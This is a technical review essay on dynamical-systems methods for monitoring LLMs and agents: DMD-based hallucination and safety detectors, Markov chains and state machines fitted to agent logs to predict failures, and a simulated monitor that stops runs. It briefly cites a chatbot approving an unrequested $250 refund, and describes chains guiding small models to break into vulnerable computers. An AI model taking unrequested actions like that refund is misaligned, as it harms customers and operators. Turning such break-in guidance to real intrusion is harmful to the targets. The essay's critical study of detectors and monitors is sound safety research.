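An embedding model is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Many of these models can produce one embedding per token, so a 200-token answer becomes a path of 200 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

The simplest model of this path makes each coordinate of the next point a weighted sum of the coordinates of the current one. If z(k) is the point at token k and the matrix A holds the weights, then

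z(k+1) = A·z(k)

To fit A by least squares, the modeller puts all the current points side by side in a matrix X and the points that follow them in a matrix X⁺. The best A is

A = X⁺X†

where X† is the pseudoinverse of X, which does the job of an inverse when X has none. In two dimensions, suppose the point after (1, 0) is (0, 0.5) and the point after (0, 1) is (−0.5, 0). Those two following points are then the columns of A. With 500 coordinates A has 250,000 entries, and the data determine A only in the directions that the text visits, so poor excitation is a problem here too.

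There is no reason to expect text to follow a linear rule. Koopman theory offers a way around this by tracking measurements of a system instead of its state. If F is the rule that moves the state x one step forward and g is any measurement of the state, the Koopman operator K gives the measurement's value one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even if F is not, because the next value of the sum of two measurements is the sum of their next values. But there are infinitely many possible measurements.

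Sometimes a few extra coordinates are enough. Suppose p(k+1) = 0.5·p(k) and q(k+1) = 0.5·q(k) + p(k)². The squared term makes the system nonlinear, but if we add r = p² as a third coordinate, then r(k+1) = 0.25·r(k) and q(k+1) = 0.5·q(k) + r(k), so all three equations are linear. Squaring the voltage in Ljung's heater example served the same purpose.

Nobody knows which measurements of text would evolve linearly. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) uses least squares to fit a matrix A that maps the available measurements at one step to those at the next, and treats A as a finite approximation of the Koopman operator. Extended DMD first adds functions of the measurements, such as squares and products. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) mentions work from 2019 that applied DMD to sequences of words to build sentence embeddings.

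### A hallucination detector with two models

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, use extended DMD to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by an LLM. Their method needs only the text of the answer:

1. Take answers already labelled accurate or hallucinated, and compute an embedding for every token.
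2. Keep the 500 directions in which the embeddings vary most, and add polynomial terms up to the fourth power for some of the leading ones.
3. Fit one matrix, A_c, to the accurate answers and another, A_h, to the hallucinated ones.
4. For a new answer, use each matrix to predict every point from the one before. Sum the squared residuals to get S_c and S_h, leaving out the added polynomial terms.
5. Compute the score ΔE = √S_h − √S_c, and label the answer a hallucination if the score is below a threshold η.

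A two-dimensional example shows how the residuals determine the label. Let A_c be the matrix found above, which rotates a point 90° anticlockwise about the origin and halves its distance from the origin. Let A_h be the matrix that does the same but clockwise. A new answer has three tokens, with embeddings (4, 0), (0.4, 1.8) and (−1, 0.4).

| | From (4, 0) | From (0.4, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of A_c | (0, 2) | (−0.9, 0.2) |
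| Prediction of A_h | (0, −2) | (0.9, −0.2) |
| Actual next point | (0.4, 1.8) | (−1, 0.4) |
| Squared residual of A_c | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Squared residual of A_h | 14.60 | 3.97 |

The sums are S_c = 0.25 and S_h = 18.57, so ΔE = 4.31 − 0.50 = 3.81. With a threshold of zero, the answer counts as accurate.

Wilson and Akrout tested the detector on three datasets with five embedding models. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so random guessing scores 50%. The WikiBio figures are areas under the precision-recall curve for finding false sentences, where random guessing scores 73.0.

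| Dataset | Material for fitting and testing | Detector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 2,000 entries for fitting, 8,000 for testing; summaries | 80.1–99.3% balanced accuracy | Several LLMs asked directly, all less accurate |
| WikiBio | 206 biographies for fitting, 32 for testing; single sentences | 82.2–85.3 | SelfCheckGPT, 82.0 |
| FELM | 746 entries for fitting, 100 for testing; science, maths, reasoning and other subjects | 63.5–68.4% balanced accuracy | GPT-4, 67.1% |

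Other methods beat the detector on some measures. GPT-4 had a higher F1 score on FELM (48.3 against the detector's best of 44.8), and SelfCheckGPT was slightly better at identifying accurate sentences in WikiBio. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of hallucinations caught. Wilson and Akrout also chose the threshold that maximised each reported F1 score and balanced accuracy, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

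The main attraction of the two-model detector is that it should need much less computation than SelfCheckGPT, which has the LLM answer the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. The detector uses a single answer, one pass through an embedding model (the smallest has 30 million parameters) and some matrix multiplication. However, Wilson and Akrout do not report running times or prices, and somebody has to supply the labelled answers.

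The 99.3% on HaluEval may overstate how well the method detects hallucinations. HaluEval pairs reference summaries with false ones that ChatGPT wrote on request, so the two classes differ in who wrote them as well as in whether they are accurate. A detector could score well by recognising ChatGPT's style, and Wilson and Akrout report no test that rules this out. In WikiBio and FELM, LLMs wrote both the true and the false sentences, and balanced accuracy on these datasets never exceeds 70%.

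The fitted matrices are also tied to one embedding model. When Wilson and Akrout fitted them on one model's embeddings and tested them on another's, balanced accuracy on HaluEval was below 55% for 15 of the 20 pairs, and 63.0% for the best pair. The embeddings that gave 99.3% use the tokens both before and after each position. This is fine for grading a finished answer, but the detector isn't really forecasting, and its score might be different if it were applied halfway through an answer.

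*Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) extends the method to unsafe answers. Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson fit one matrix each for safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe responses and unsafe responses, then add the squared residuals for the prompt to those for the response. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless exchanges, their best F1 score over all test samples was 80.0%, while a model trained specifically for moderation had reached up to 87.3%.

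Much of this performance comes from the prompt. On BeaverTails samples of at least 150 tokens, the method was 77.0% accurate from the prompt alone and 81.4% accurate from the prompt and answer together. It can apparently use the kind of question to predict that an answer will be unsafe. A predictor of agent failures might similarly do well by identifying hard tasks.

Akrout and colleagues motivate the extension partly with an example that is close to an agent failure. A customer asks where a parcel is, and the chatbot approves a $250 refund that nobody requested. They point out that the question and the reply each look harmless, and that only the combination is dangerous. But their matrices model the prompt and the response separately, and the score only adds up the errors, so if both parts look safe on their own, the sum will too.

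### When two systems can be told apart

In the two-dimensional example, only the order of the points distinguishes the two systems. If both systems receive the same random noise at each step, equally strong in every direction, they produce identical clouds of points, so a classifier that ignores the order can only guess. Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, prove more generally that two linear systems can have very different dynamics and yet almost the same distribution of points.

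They then prove that comparing residuals avoids the problem, assuming that the embeddings, including the added polynomial terms, follow one of two linear rules plus noise. They also assume that both rules are stable, so the effect of any disturbance dies out, and that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one token to the next.

The key quantity is what they call dynamical discriminability, written δ², which is the average squared distance between the two models' predictions over the points the text visits. A large difference between the two matrices in some direction does not increase δ² if the text never goes in that direction. In the example, with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, δ² is about 2.7.

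The probability of a wrong label falls exponentially with the length of the answer. If the noise averages zero and the threshold is close enough to zero, the number of tokens needed to keep the error below ε is at most of the order of

(σ²/δ²)² · ln(1/ε)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in its strongest direction. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% therefore doubles the bound, and halving δ² quadruples it. The proof leaves a constant unspecified, so the formula shows how the required length scales but does not give a number of tokens for a particular detector.

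The guarantee also accounts for limited data only in the length of the answer being classified. It assumes both matrices are known, but in practice the modeller estimates them from labelled answers. The theorem does not account for the error in those estimates or give the number of labelled answers needed.

Akrout and Wilson tested whether real text meets the assumptions by checking 80,000 residuals from HaluEval, and found roughly bell-shaped distributions in the three leading directions. They also found that the separation between the score and zero, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the answer's length, as the theory predicts. This growth is weaker support than it seems, because almost any score that adds up a small, steady difference per token would show it, including one that detects writing style.

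At least one assumption cannot hold exactly. The theory requires the whole state to be Gaussian, but the method adds squares of some coordinates to the state, and a square can't be Gaussian because it is never negative. The guarantee is best read as an explanation of why order and length can help, not as a basis for estimating a detector's error rate.

### Debates between agents

The same mathematics can describe a group of agents that revise their answers over several rounds. The state is everything the agents currently believe, and each round is one step. *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis* (Khan and Dey, 2026) uses extended DMD to predict how many rounds a debate needs before the agents agree.

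Their method relies on eigenvalues, which for a linear system are the factors by which certain patterns shrink or grow at each step. The pattern of disagreement that shrinks most slowly has the eigenvalue λ₂. If λ₂ is 0.5, that disagreement halves every round. The number of rounds until disagreement falls to a fraction ε of its initial level is then

T = ln(1/ε) / (−ln|λ₂|)

Khan and Dey tested this on 24 configurations of 8, 16 or 32 agents, varying how densely the agents were connected, how fast they changed their minds and how strongly they favoured like-minded neighbours. For each configuration, they fitted the model to 12 debates and compared the deadline with the lengths of 20 new debates. The deadline was at least as long as the average debate in 23 of the 24 configurations, and the median deadline was twice as long as necessary. A fixed budget of five rounds, which is generous by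 current standards, was long enough in only 4% of configurations.

They also simulated debates over multiple-choice questions. They estimated |λ₂| = 0.881 from 15 training debates, and with ε = 0.05 the formula predicts that a group will settle by round 24. The majority answer was stable from round 24 on in all 60 held-out debates, but it was correct in only 67% of them, so predicting that a group will settle is little help in predicting whether its answer will be right.

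The agents in these debates were simulated vectors, not LLMs. In each round, every vector moved part of the way towards a weighted average of its neighbours. This update is nearly linear, and plain DMD predicted the deadlines about as well as the version with added nonlinear terms. When agents strongly favoured like-minded neighbours, the estimated |λ₂| of 0.983 implied a deadline of about 175 rounds, but no debate had converged after 200. Khan and Dey conclude that the method should not give a deadline in such cases. Debates between LLMs could be even harder to predict, since *ReLaX* (2025), which applies Koopman methods to reasoning models, warns that DMD often produces spurious eigenvalues for complex systems.

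For real LLMs there is a study that uses the name system identification. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from symptoms over five rounds of revision. Each agent gave probabilities for its leading candidates, so no embedding was necessary. The fitted rule for agent i, which sees the answer of one neighbour j, is

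x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) − α·(x_i(k) − x_j(k)) − β_i·(x_i(k) − b_i)

The first correction pulls the agent towards its neighbour, and the second pulls it towards a hidden "anchor" b_i, which Pokharel and Dantu interpret as the agent's own internal belief. They ran ten cases three times with each of three LLMs, fitted the rule to two runs of a case and predicted the changes in the third. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average change, and negative for worse ones.

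| LLM | Anchor model, data used for fitting | Anchor model, held-out run | Best simpler model, held-out run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 | 0.13 |

The anchor model looks good for all three LLMs on the data used to fit it, but it works for only one on held-out runs. Even that test used another run of the same case, which is easier than predicting a new disease. Five transitions per run are also too few to estimate the parameters precisely. The 95% confidence interval for β_i included zero for between 46% and 87% of agents, depending on the LLM. Llama was the most predictable LLM but also the least accurate, with the right diagnosis in 43% of runs against 57% for the others. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge most of these limits.

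### What changes with tools and long runs

None of these studies tests a tool-using agent, and there seems to be no published test of linear embedding models on long runs with tools. The equation z(k+1) = A·z(k) has no input term, but an agent's next message depends heavily on what its tools return. The natural extension is z(k+1) = A·z(k) + B·u(k), where u(k) is the embedding of the latest tool result and B is a second matrix to fit. Without the added term, an unexpected error message from a tool would count as a failure of the model.

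The modeller would also have to choose the length of a step. With one embedding per token, a run gives many transitions, but most describe grammar or program syntax. One embedding per message is closer to the agent's decisions, but a run of 50 messages gives only 49 transitions to fit a matrix with up to 250,000 entries.

Linear rules may also fit agents' tasks less well than they fit short answers. In *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations*, Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman (2026) fitted a linear map from the embedding of a prompt to the embedding of its response. The average correlation between matched features of the two fell as tasks became more open-ended, from 0.79 for summarising to 0.71 for brainstorming and 0.68 for creative writing, compared with 0.30 for randomly paired prompts and responses. The study used human responses and four small LLMs, the largest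 with 1.1 billion parameters.

The most serious difficulty is probably that many agent failures come from one bad step. The guarantees of better detection on longer texts depend on the assumption that every token adds a little evidence. If an agent edits the wrong file at step 12 and then works normally for 200 more steps, those later steps add noise to the total score but no evidence of the failure, so a longer run makes the failure harder to detect.

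## Fitting state machines to an agent's actions

A finite-state machine is a set of states with a rule for moving between them. In a machine for run logs, each activity (search, edit, test) moves the machine from its current state to the next, and an activity with no transition from the current state is not allowed. A Markov chain adds a probability to each transition, which depends only on the current state. Unlike the linear models of text, neither requires turning steps into vectors. Because an agent has few tools, the same states recur often enough to estimate the probabilities by counting transitions.

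A chain can also forecast how a run will end. Suppose that after an edit an agent runs a test 80% of the time and otherwise submits broken code and fails. After a test it succeeds 50% of the time, goes back to editing 40% of the time and fails 10% of the time. The probabilities of eventual success then satisfy

s(edit) = 0.8·s(test)
s(test) = 0.5 + 0.4·s(edit)

The solution is s(edit) = 0.59 and s(test) = 0.74, so the risk of failure is 41% after an edit and 26% after a test. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) solves for s with any number of states using s = (I − Q)⁻¹·R, where I is the identity matrix, Q holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and R holds the probabilities of moving straight to success.

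### Building a machine from logs

The most detailed study of this approach is *Automata from Agent Traces*, by Seonglae Cho and colleagues. Their construction is simple enough to do by hand. Take three invented runs of a coding agent:

- search, edit, test, submit
- search, edit, test, edit, test, submit
- search, edit, submit

The first step is to build a prefix tree, in which runs share a path until their activities differ. Here the tree has nine nodes and replays all three runs exactly. Trees built from real logs can have tens of thousands of nodes, too many to estimate anything from.

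Cho and colleagues then merge all the nodes reached by the same activity. The two "test" nodes become one state, as do the two "edit" nodes and the three "submit" nodes. This leaves five states: start, search, edit, test and submit. The machine now has a loop between edit and test, so it allows a run with ten rounds of editing and testing, although the logs contain no such run.

To remove one-off digressions, the third step drops every transition that occurs only once in all the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state. In the three invented runs, this would delete the skipped test and the return to editing, which could be the most useful transitions for predicting failure. This problem matters much less with thousands of runs.

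The probabilities come from the counts:

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + α) / (C(q) + α·|A|)

C(q, a) is the number of times activity a followed state q, C(q) is the number of steps taken from q, and |A| is the number of different activities. The constant α keeps steps that never occurred from getting a probability of zero. With α = 1 and nothing dropped, the three runs give these probabilities after an edit:

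| Next activity | Count | Probability | Surprise, −log₂ P |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | 3 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| submit | 1 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| edit | 0 | 0.125 | 3 bits |
| search | 0 | 0.125 | 3 bits |

The average surprise per step is called the cross-entropy. At 1 bit, the next step is as uncertain as a coin toss.

### How many runs are enough

With too few runs, the machine will lack some transitions. If a transition appears in a fraction p of runs, the probability that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). For r transitions that are each at least this common, the probability of missing any of them is at most r·e^(−pN). To keep it below δ, the modeller needs

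N ≥ (1/p)·ln(r/δ)

Cho and colleagues apply this bound to logs of SWE-agent, a coding agent whose state machine has 51 transitions. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 100·ln(1,020), or about 693 runs. The formula of Fournier and colleagues gave 299 runs for seeing a single 1% branch, so covering all 51 transitions takes a little over twice as many.

The bound only guarantees that each transition occurs at least once, but the third step drops transitions that occur exactly once. About 920 runs would be enough for each of the 51 transitions to appear in at least two runs. Estimating the probabilities takes even more data, because a transition that occurs in 1% of runs will appear in only about seven of 693. The bound also assumes that the agent and its mix of tasks stay the same.

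### Small machines and near-perfect replay

Cho and colleagues evaluated the method on twelve public sets of logs, keeping 20% of the runs in each for testing. Nine of the sets have outcome labels suitable for failure prediction. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the probability that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

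| Dataset | Agent's work | Runs | Activities | States | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 8,337 | 24 | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 14 | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop applications | 5,000 | 24 | 25 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 17 | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 0.799 |
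| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 18 | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | Desktop applications | 2,166 | 26 | 27 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | Coding | 500 | 9 | 10 | 0.703 |

The merge creates one state per activity and adds a start state, so the number of states is always one more than the number of activities. If a machine has 25 states, the labelling rules produced 24 labels, which isn't evidence that the agent's behaviour is simple. An earlier abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* called the machines "provably minimal", but the latest version drops that claim.

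The machines have 15 to 3,036 times fewer states than those built by RPNI, an older algorithm. But RPNI needs examples of impossible runs to determine which states it can merge, and logs contain only runs that happened. Without such examples it merges very few states, so it is a weak baseline.

Replay is also an easy test. On average, the machines could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs, but this only requires each pair of neighbouring activities to have occurred before. A single-state machine that allows everything would score 100%, and another baseline, EDSM, produced such a machine.

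The appendices to *Automata from Agent Traces* partly answer this objection by showing that the machines do rule out many sequences. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the activities within real runs, the machines rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs. They also rejected between 61% and 100% of runs in which one activity had been deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped with its neighbour, depending on the dataset and the kind of change. However, many of the machines' rules are about the format of the log. A tool's result has to follow the tool call, and the user has to reply after the customer-service agent writes to them. Good and bad runs obey these rules equally, which helps explain why replay on its own predicts failure no better than chance.

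### Predicting the next step

Averaged over five datasets, the cross-entropy for predicting the next activity was 3.47 bits with a model that assigns every activity equal probability, 2.44 bits with a model that uses only how common each activity is, and 0.93 bits with the state machine. The drop from 2.44 to 0.93 bits is equivalent to narrowing the choice from about five equally likely activities to about two.

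A table of which activity follows which predicts about as well as the state machine. Its cross-entropy was within 0.0009 bits of the machine's on all twelve datasets, as expected when the state is the last activity. Logistic regression on the last seven activities had a cross-entropy of 0.75 bits, and adding the machine's state lowered it to 0.73 bits.

Cho and colleagues also gave the machine's predictions to an LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, and asked it to name the agent's next activity. On all eight datasets they tried, the LLM was 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points more accurate with these predictions than with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that lists common sequences from successful runs. Its accuracy depended heavily on the format. On the retail tasks, it was right 65.1% of the time with a short list of likely continuations but only 52.2% with the whole machine, slightly worse than with Agent Workflow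 Memory (52.9%).

The largest margin is on SWE-smith, where the LLM scored 100% with the machine's help. That score is hard to reconcile with the entropy estimate from Cho and colleagues, who found that knowing the last activity on that dataset still leaves about 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the next one. The 300 test cases may have been unusually easy.

### Predicting failures

To predict failures, Cho and colleagues replay each run through the machine and record how often it visits each state, how long the messages in that state are, how often errors occur and how visits change over time. They add five measures of surprise and train a classifier made of 200 small decision trees. The classifier's AUROCs, shown in the table, are as high as 0.941.

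It isn't clear how much the state machine contributes. Each state is an activity, so the error rate in the "edit" state is just the error rate of edits, which requires no state machine to compute. In a comparison on SWE-agent using a simpler classifier, the features recorded for each state gave an AUROC of 0.813, and statistics of the activity sequence alone gave 0.793. Only the per-state features included message lengths and errors, which could account for the difference.

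The classifier also uses the whole run. On SWE-agent, the strongest feature is whether the agent submits its work. According to a web article on *Automata from Agent Traces*, 94.8% of successful runs and 55.7% of failed runs do. This feature alone gives an AUROC of about 0.70, but it isn't known until the run ends. The classifier's AUROC was 0.66 on the first quarter of each run, 0.73 on the first half and 0.77 on the whole run. The partial-run figures are slightly optimistic for live use, since one can't tell when a run is a quarter or half finished. All three figures may also partly reflect differences between tasks, because *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.841 from task properties alone.

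Cho and colleagues then simulated a monitor that stops a run when it returns to earlier states too often. On SWE-agent, the monitor stopped runs 32% of the way through on average. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of the runs it stopped were failures. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so stopping every run would have been almost as precise. Together, these figures imply that the monitor would have stopped about 84% of the runs that were going to succeed.

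Dividing the monitor's precision by the overall failure rate gives 1.02 for SWE-agent, 1.27 for the airline tasks, 0.95 for retail and 1.00 for SWE-smith, so only the airline monitor was clearly better than stopping runs at random. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the SWE-agent result mostly reflects the high failure rate. A stricter threshold looks more useful for SWE-agent because all the runs it stopped were failures, though it caught only 11.3% of failures. Web browsing would need a different rule, because successful WebArena runs contained more loops than failed ones, 9.9 against 6.4 on average.

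### Combining evidence from several steps

Transition probabilities can also be used to estimate a run's risk of failure. Suppose that after an edit, successful runs skip testing 20% of the time and failed runs skip it 80% of the time. A skip is four times as likely in a run that will fail, so each one multiplies the odds of failure by 4, and two multiply them by 16. If half of all runs fail, the odds after two skips are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If only one run in ten fails, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. Running a test after an edit divides the odds by 4, which cancels the effect of one skip.

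Doing this for every transition gives the likelihood ratio of the whole run. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more failures than a threshold on this ratio at the same rate of false alarms. This holds only if the probabilities are right and each step depends only on the current state.

The two skips show why the second condition matters. The agent may have skipped the first test because the repository has no tests, in which case it will skip the next one whether or not the run will fail. If failing and successful runs are both 90% likely to skip a second time, the second skip is no evidence of failure, and the risk stays at 80%.

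On real logs the method does much worse than in the example. Cho and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.626 on SWE-agent, where the probabilities of the next step are very similar in successful and failed runs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, was at most 0.014 at any state, while the example's invented 20% and 80% would give at least 0.19. Statistics of the same activity sequences reached an AUROC of 0.793, so most of the useful information seems to lie in longer patterns, such as run length and repetition. On SWE-smith the likelihood ratio did about as well as the features recorded for each state (0.711 against 0.718).

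### One machine for four LLMs

The tau2-bench logs record GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempting the same customer-service tasks. Cho and colleagues conclude that the harness shapes behaviour more than the LLM does, partly because one state machine perfectly replayed all four LLMs' runs. This is weak evidence, because a machine built from all four LLMs' logs contains every transition that occurred more than once in them, so it would replay the runs well even if the LLMs behaved very differently.

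The appendix contains a better test, which replays one LLM's runs on a state machine built from another's logs. On average, the machine could follow 96.2% of the steps on airline tasks, 97.2% on retail and 99.0% on telecom, so the four LLMs mostly use the same transitions. The rules of the message format must account for some of this agreement, but probably not all of it.

But this test doesn't show that the harness is the cause, because all four LLMs used the same harness, tools and tasks. Replaying one dataset's runs through another dataset's machine gave scores between 0 and 51%, but the tasks, tools and labels also changed. Separating the harness's effect from the LLM's would take a grid of harnesses and LLMs like the one Zhang and colleagues ran.

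The signs of failure were less consistent across LLMs than the transitions. A failure classifier had an average AUROC of 0.877 on new runs of the LLM it was trained on and 0.786 on runs of the other three. The drop was largest for the airline tasks, from 0.926 to 0.773. For the worst pair of LLMs on the retail tasks, the AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance. An operator who changes the LLM can probably keep the list of possible transitions, but the failure predictor may no longer work.

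### When older history matters

Merging states by last activity discards everything that happened earlier. Suppose an agent always edits, tests, edits again, tests again and submits. In a machine with a single "test" state, the agent is equally likely to edit or submit after each test. The machine therefore predicts that half of all runs will submit after one test and that one in eight will run more than three tests, although every run has exactly two. Defining states by the last two activities doesn't help, because both tests come straight after an edit. The states need the last three activities to distinguish the first test from the second.

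*Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes a check for this kind of mistake. It fits one chain that remembers a single step and another that remembers two, and compares them by the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of free parameters, L is the probability the model gives to the observed runs, and a lower AIC is better. With 24 activities, the first chain has 552 transition parameters and the second has 13,248, so the second must fit the runs far better to get a lower AIC.

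On 15 simulated sets of logs in which each step depended on the previous two, the AIC check rejected the one-step chain every time. A second check, which compares the predicted and actual number of steps to success, never rejected it. A chain can apparently predict how long successful runs take but get their steps wrong. The AIC check would still miss the agent in the example, whose habit shows up only with three steps of memory. The paper validates its method on simulated and controlled logs and leaves raw benchmark logs to future work.

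Real agents have some memory of this kind. On SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues estimate that the uncertainty about the next activity is 1.06 bits given the last activity, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three. However, when they based their surprise features on two activities instead of one, the average AUROC for failure prediction fell by 0.021. Using two activities creates more contexts with fewer observations of each, so the estimates become noisier.

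Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, uses the data to determine how much history to keep. It starts from the same prefix tree but merges two nodes only if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what follows them. In the example, the agent always edits after the first test and submits after the second, so with enough runs the two tests remain separate states.

On WebArena, Alergia produced 149 states and merging by last activity produced 25, which suggests that older history often affects what the agent does next. On SWE-smith and ATBench, the two methods produced the same number of states. With the same features and classifier, Cho and colleagues' machines predicted failures better than Alergia's on eight of nine datasets and tied on the other. On telecom, their AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.748 for Alergia's. Cho and colleagues attribute their machines' better predictions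 to Alergia's having fewer observations per state, so the result might change with far more runs.

### Hidden phases

A hidden Markov model assumes that the agent passes through phases that the log doesn't record, each with its own probabilities for the activities. The same activity, such as reading a file, can therefore belong to an early phase of exploration or a later phase of checking. The fitting algorithm estimates the phases from the logs, but the modeller usually has to choose how many there are.

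*AutoSpec* (2026), a study of AI-written software with machine-checked proofs, fits a five-phase model to the pooled tool calls of eight agents. Each call has one of five labels, such as read, write or build, and each phase is named after its most common labels. All the agents share one model, so their phases are comparable. The "read" phase accounts for 16% of Opus 5.5's calls and 53% of GLM 5.3's, while GPT 6 spends 73% of its calls in a phase that mixes writing and reading. The agents' habits clearly differ, but these percentages don't show which habits lead to failure.

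In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho and colleagues say that they set the number of hidden states in their hidden Markov model to match their own state machine. The model's agreement with the machine on this number is therefore no evidence that their machines reflect real structure. The web article on the paper argues that they must, because three different methods, including the hidden Markov model, arrive at nearly the same number of states.

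### Process mining

Process mining was developed for business records such as orders and invoices. It starts from an event log, in which each event has a case identifier (here, the run), an activity and a time. Discovery algorithms turn the log into a workflow diagram, and conformance checking compares runs with the intended workflow. The standard discovery algorithms tend to produce diagrams that allow many sequences that never occur, which lowers a measure called precision. On the agent logs that Cho and colleagues tried, precision ranged from 0.00 to 0.80.

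Process mining can still help developers find an agent's habit and try to change it. In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth (2025) studied an agent that answers questions about semiconductor suppliers by writing database queries. It can search for an entity, describe it or run a query. They ran 69 questions ten times each and compared the 690 runs by outcome. The agent went straight from searching to querying 14% of the time in unsuccessful runs, against 9% in successful ones. By the same calculation as for the skipped tests, seeing one such jump multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.6, which is fairly weak evidence.

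Dorsch and colleagues then added rules to the prompt about which action may follow which. The jumps fell from 10% to 5%, but the share of runs that the agent judged successful also fell, from 69% to 65%. The comparison of successful and unsuccessful runs also relied on the agent's own judgement. Measured against the correct answers, the F1 score rose from 0.66 to 0.70 on the simplest questions and fell from 0.20 to 0.16 on the hardest.

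### ATLAS

ATLAS, the system Lopez-Miguel et al. built to study a penetration-testing agent, combines Alergia with labels written by an LLM. The LLM proposes categories for the agent's commands and the computer's replies, merges categories that mean the same thing, and then labels every step with a pair that records what the agent did and what it learned, such as "check privileges, found something exploitable".

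They ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 vulnerable computers and fitted a separate Markov chain for each computer. On one computer, the agent can discover that it is allowed to run any command as administrator. In the chain for that computer, the agent uses this permission immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise keeps exploring.

Lopez-Miguel and co-authors tested whether the chains contain useful knowledge by using them to guide smaller LLMs. At each step, the system located the current situation in the chain and suggested one next command. With this guidance, a 14-billion-parameter model broke into the computers in 23 of 60 attempts, compared with 1 of 60 without it. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 3 to 17. A fixed summary of the most common route to success did not help the smaller model (1 of 60), apparently because the model lost track of where it was.

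This is good evidence that the chains record how to break into these particular computers. It is weaker evidence that they predict behaviour, because the smaller models attacked the same computers that the chains came from, and the system had stored the commands that worked. The study does not test whether the chains predict which new runs will fail. Twenty runs is also very few. For a state machine with 51 transitions, the bound N ≥ (1/p)·ln(r/δ) would cover only transitions that appear in at least 35% of runs.

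*PrefixGuard* (2026) uses separate models for prediction and explanation. It learns its labels from logs and their outcomes. A recurrent predictor, which carries information forward from earlier steps, warns of failure during the run. A small state machine with a risk level for each state then shows the path the run took. *PrefixGuard* also measures how much performance is lost by using the state machine, which people can read, in place of the predictor.

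## Turning failed runs into a profile of recurring weaknesses

A state machine can predict an agent's next step without giving developers a list of what to fix. A weakness profile is such a list, and each entry describes a recurring failure pattern, the conditions in which it appears and how often it appears there. No published study seems to build one from the run logs of tool-using agents under the name system identification. Pokharel and Dantu use the term for debates between LLMs, and in *ASPIRE* the agent does the identifying. The existing methods come from research on log analysis and on improving harnesses. They differ mainly in whether they compare a failed run with other failures, successes on other tasks, or successes on the same task.

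### Grouping failures by mechanism

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, built a system in which an LLM repeatedly revises its own harness on the evidence of its failures. The LLM's weights never change. They split each benchmark into held-in tasks, whose logs the system analyses, and held-out tasks, whose logs the LLM never sees when it proposes changes. Each round has five steps:

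1. The agent attempts the tasks, and the benchmark's own checker passes or fails each run.
2. The system gives each failed held-in run three labels: why the checker rejected it, what causal role the agent's behaviour played, and which general mechanism the behaviour is an example of.
3. It groups failures whose three labels match exactly, and ranks the groups by size and by how likely a harness change is to help.
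4. The same LLM reads a summary of the groups and proposes several small edits to the harness. Each edit targets one mechanism and comes with a record of its expected effect and its risks.
5. The system runs each edited harness on both sets of tasks. It keeps an edit only if the number of passes falls on neither set and rises on at least one, and then merges the edits it has kept.

Grouping failed runs by the checker's verdict alone would put different kinds of failure together. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to write a script called extract.js. It wrote the script, hit errors when it tried to overwrite and edit it, kept trying, and finally deleted it. The checker found no file, just as it would have if the agent had never started. But an agent that never starts needs a reminder to produce the file, while this one needed a way to recover from failed edits.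 With the revised harness, in which a tool error triggers a warning about missing files, the agent recreated the script, tested its output and left it in place.

Exact matching makes the groups easy to audit, but it depends on consistent labels. Suppose the labeller gets each of the three labels right 80% of the time, independently. It then labels a whole run correctly 51% of the time, and two runs with the same true cause both get the correct labels 26% of the time. These errors could split a common weakness into several small groups that each rank low.

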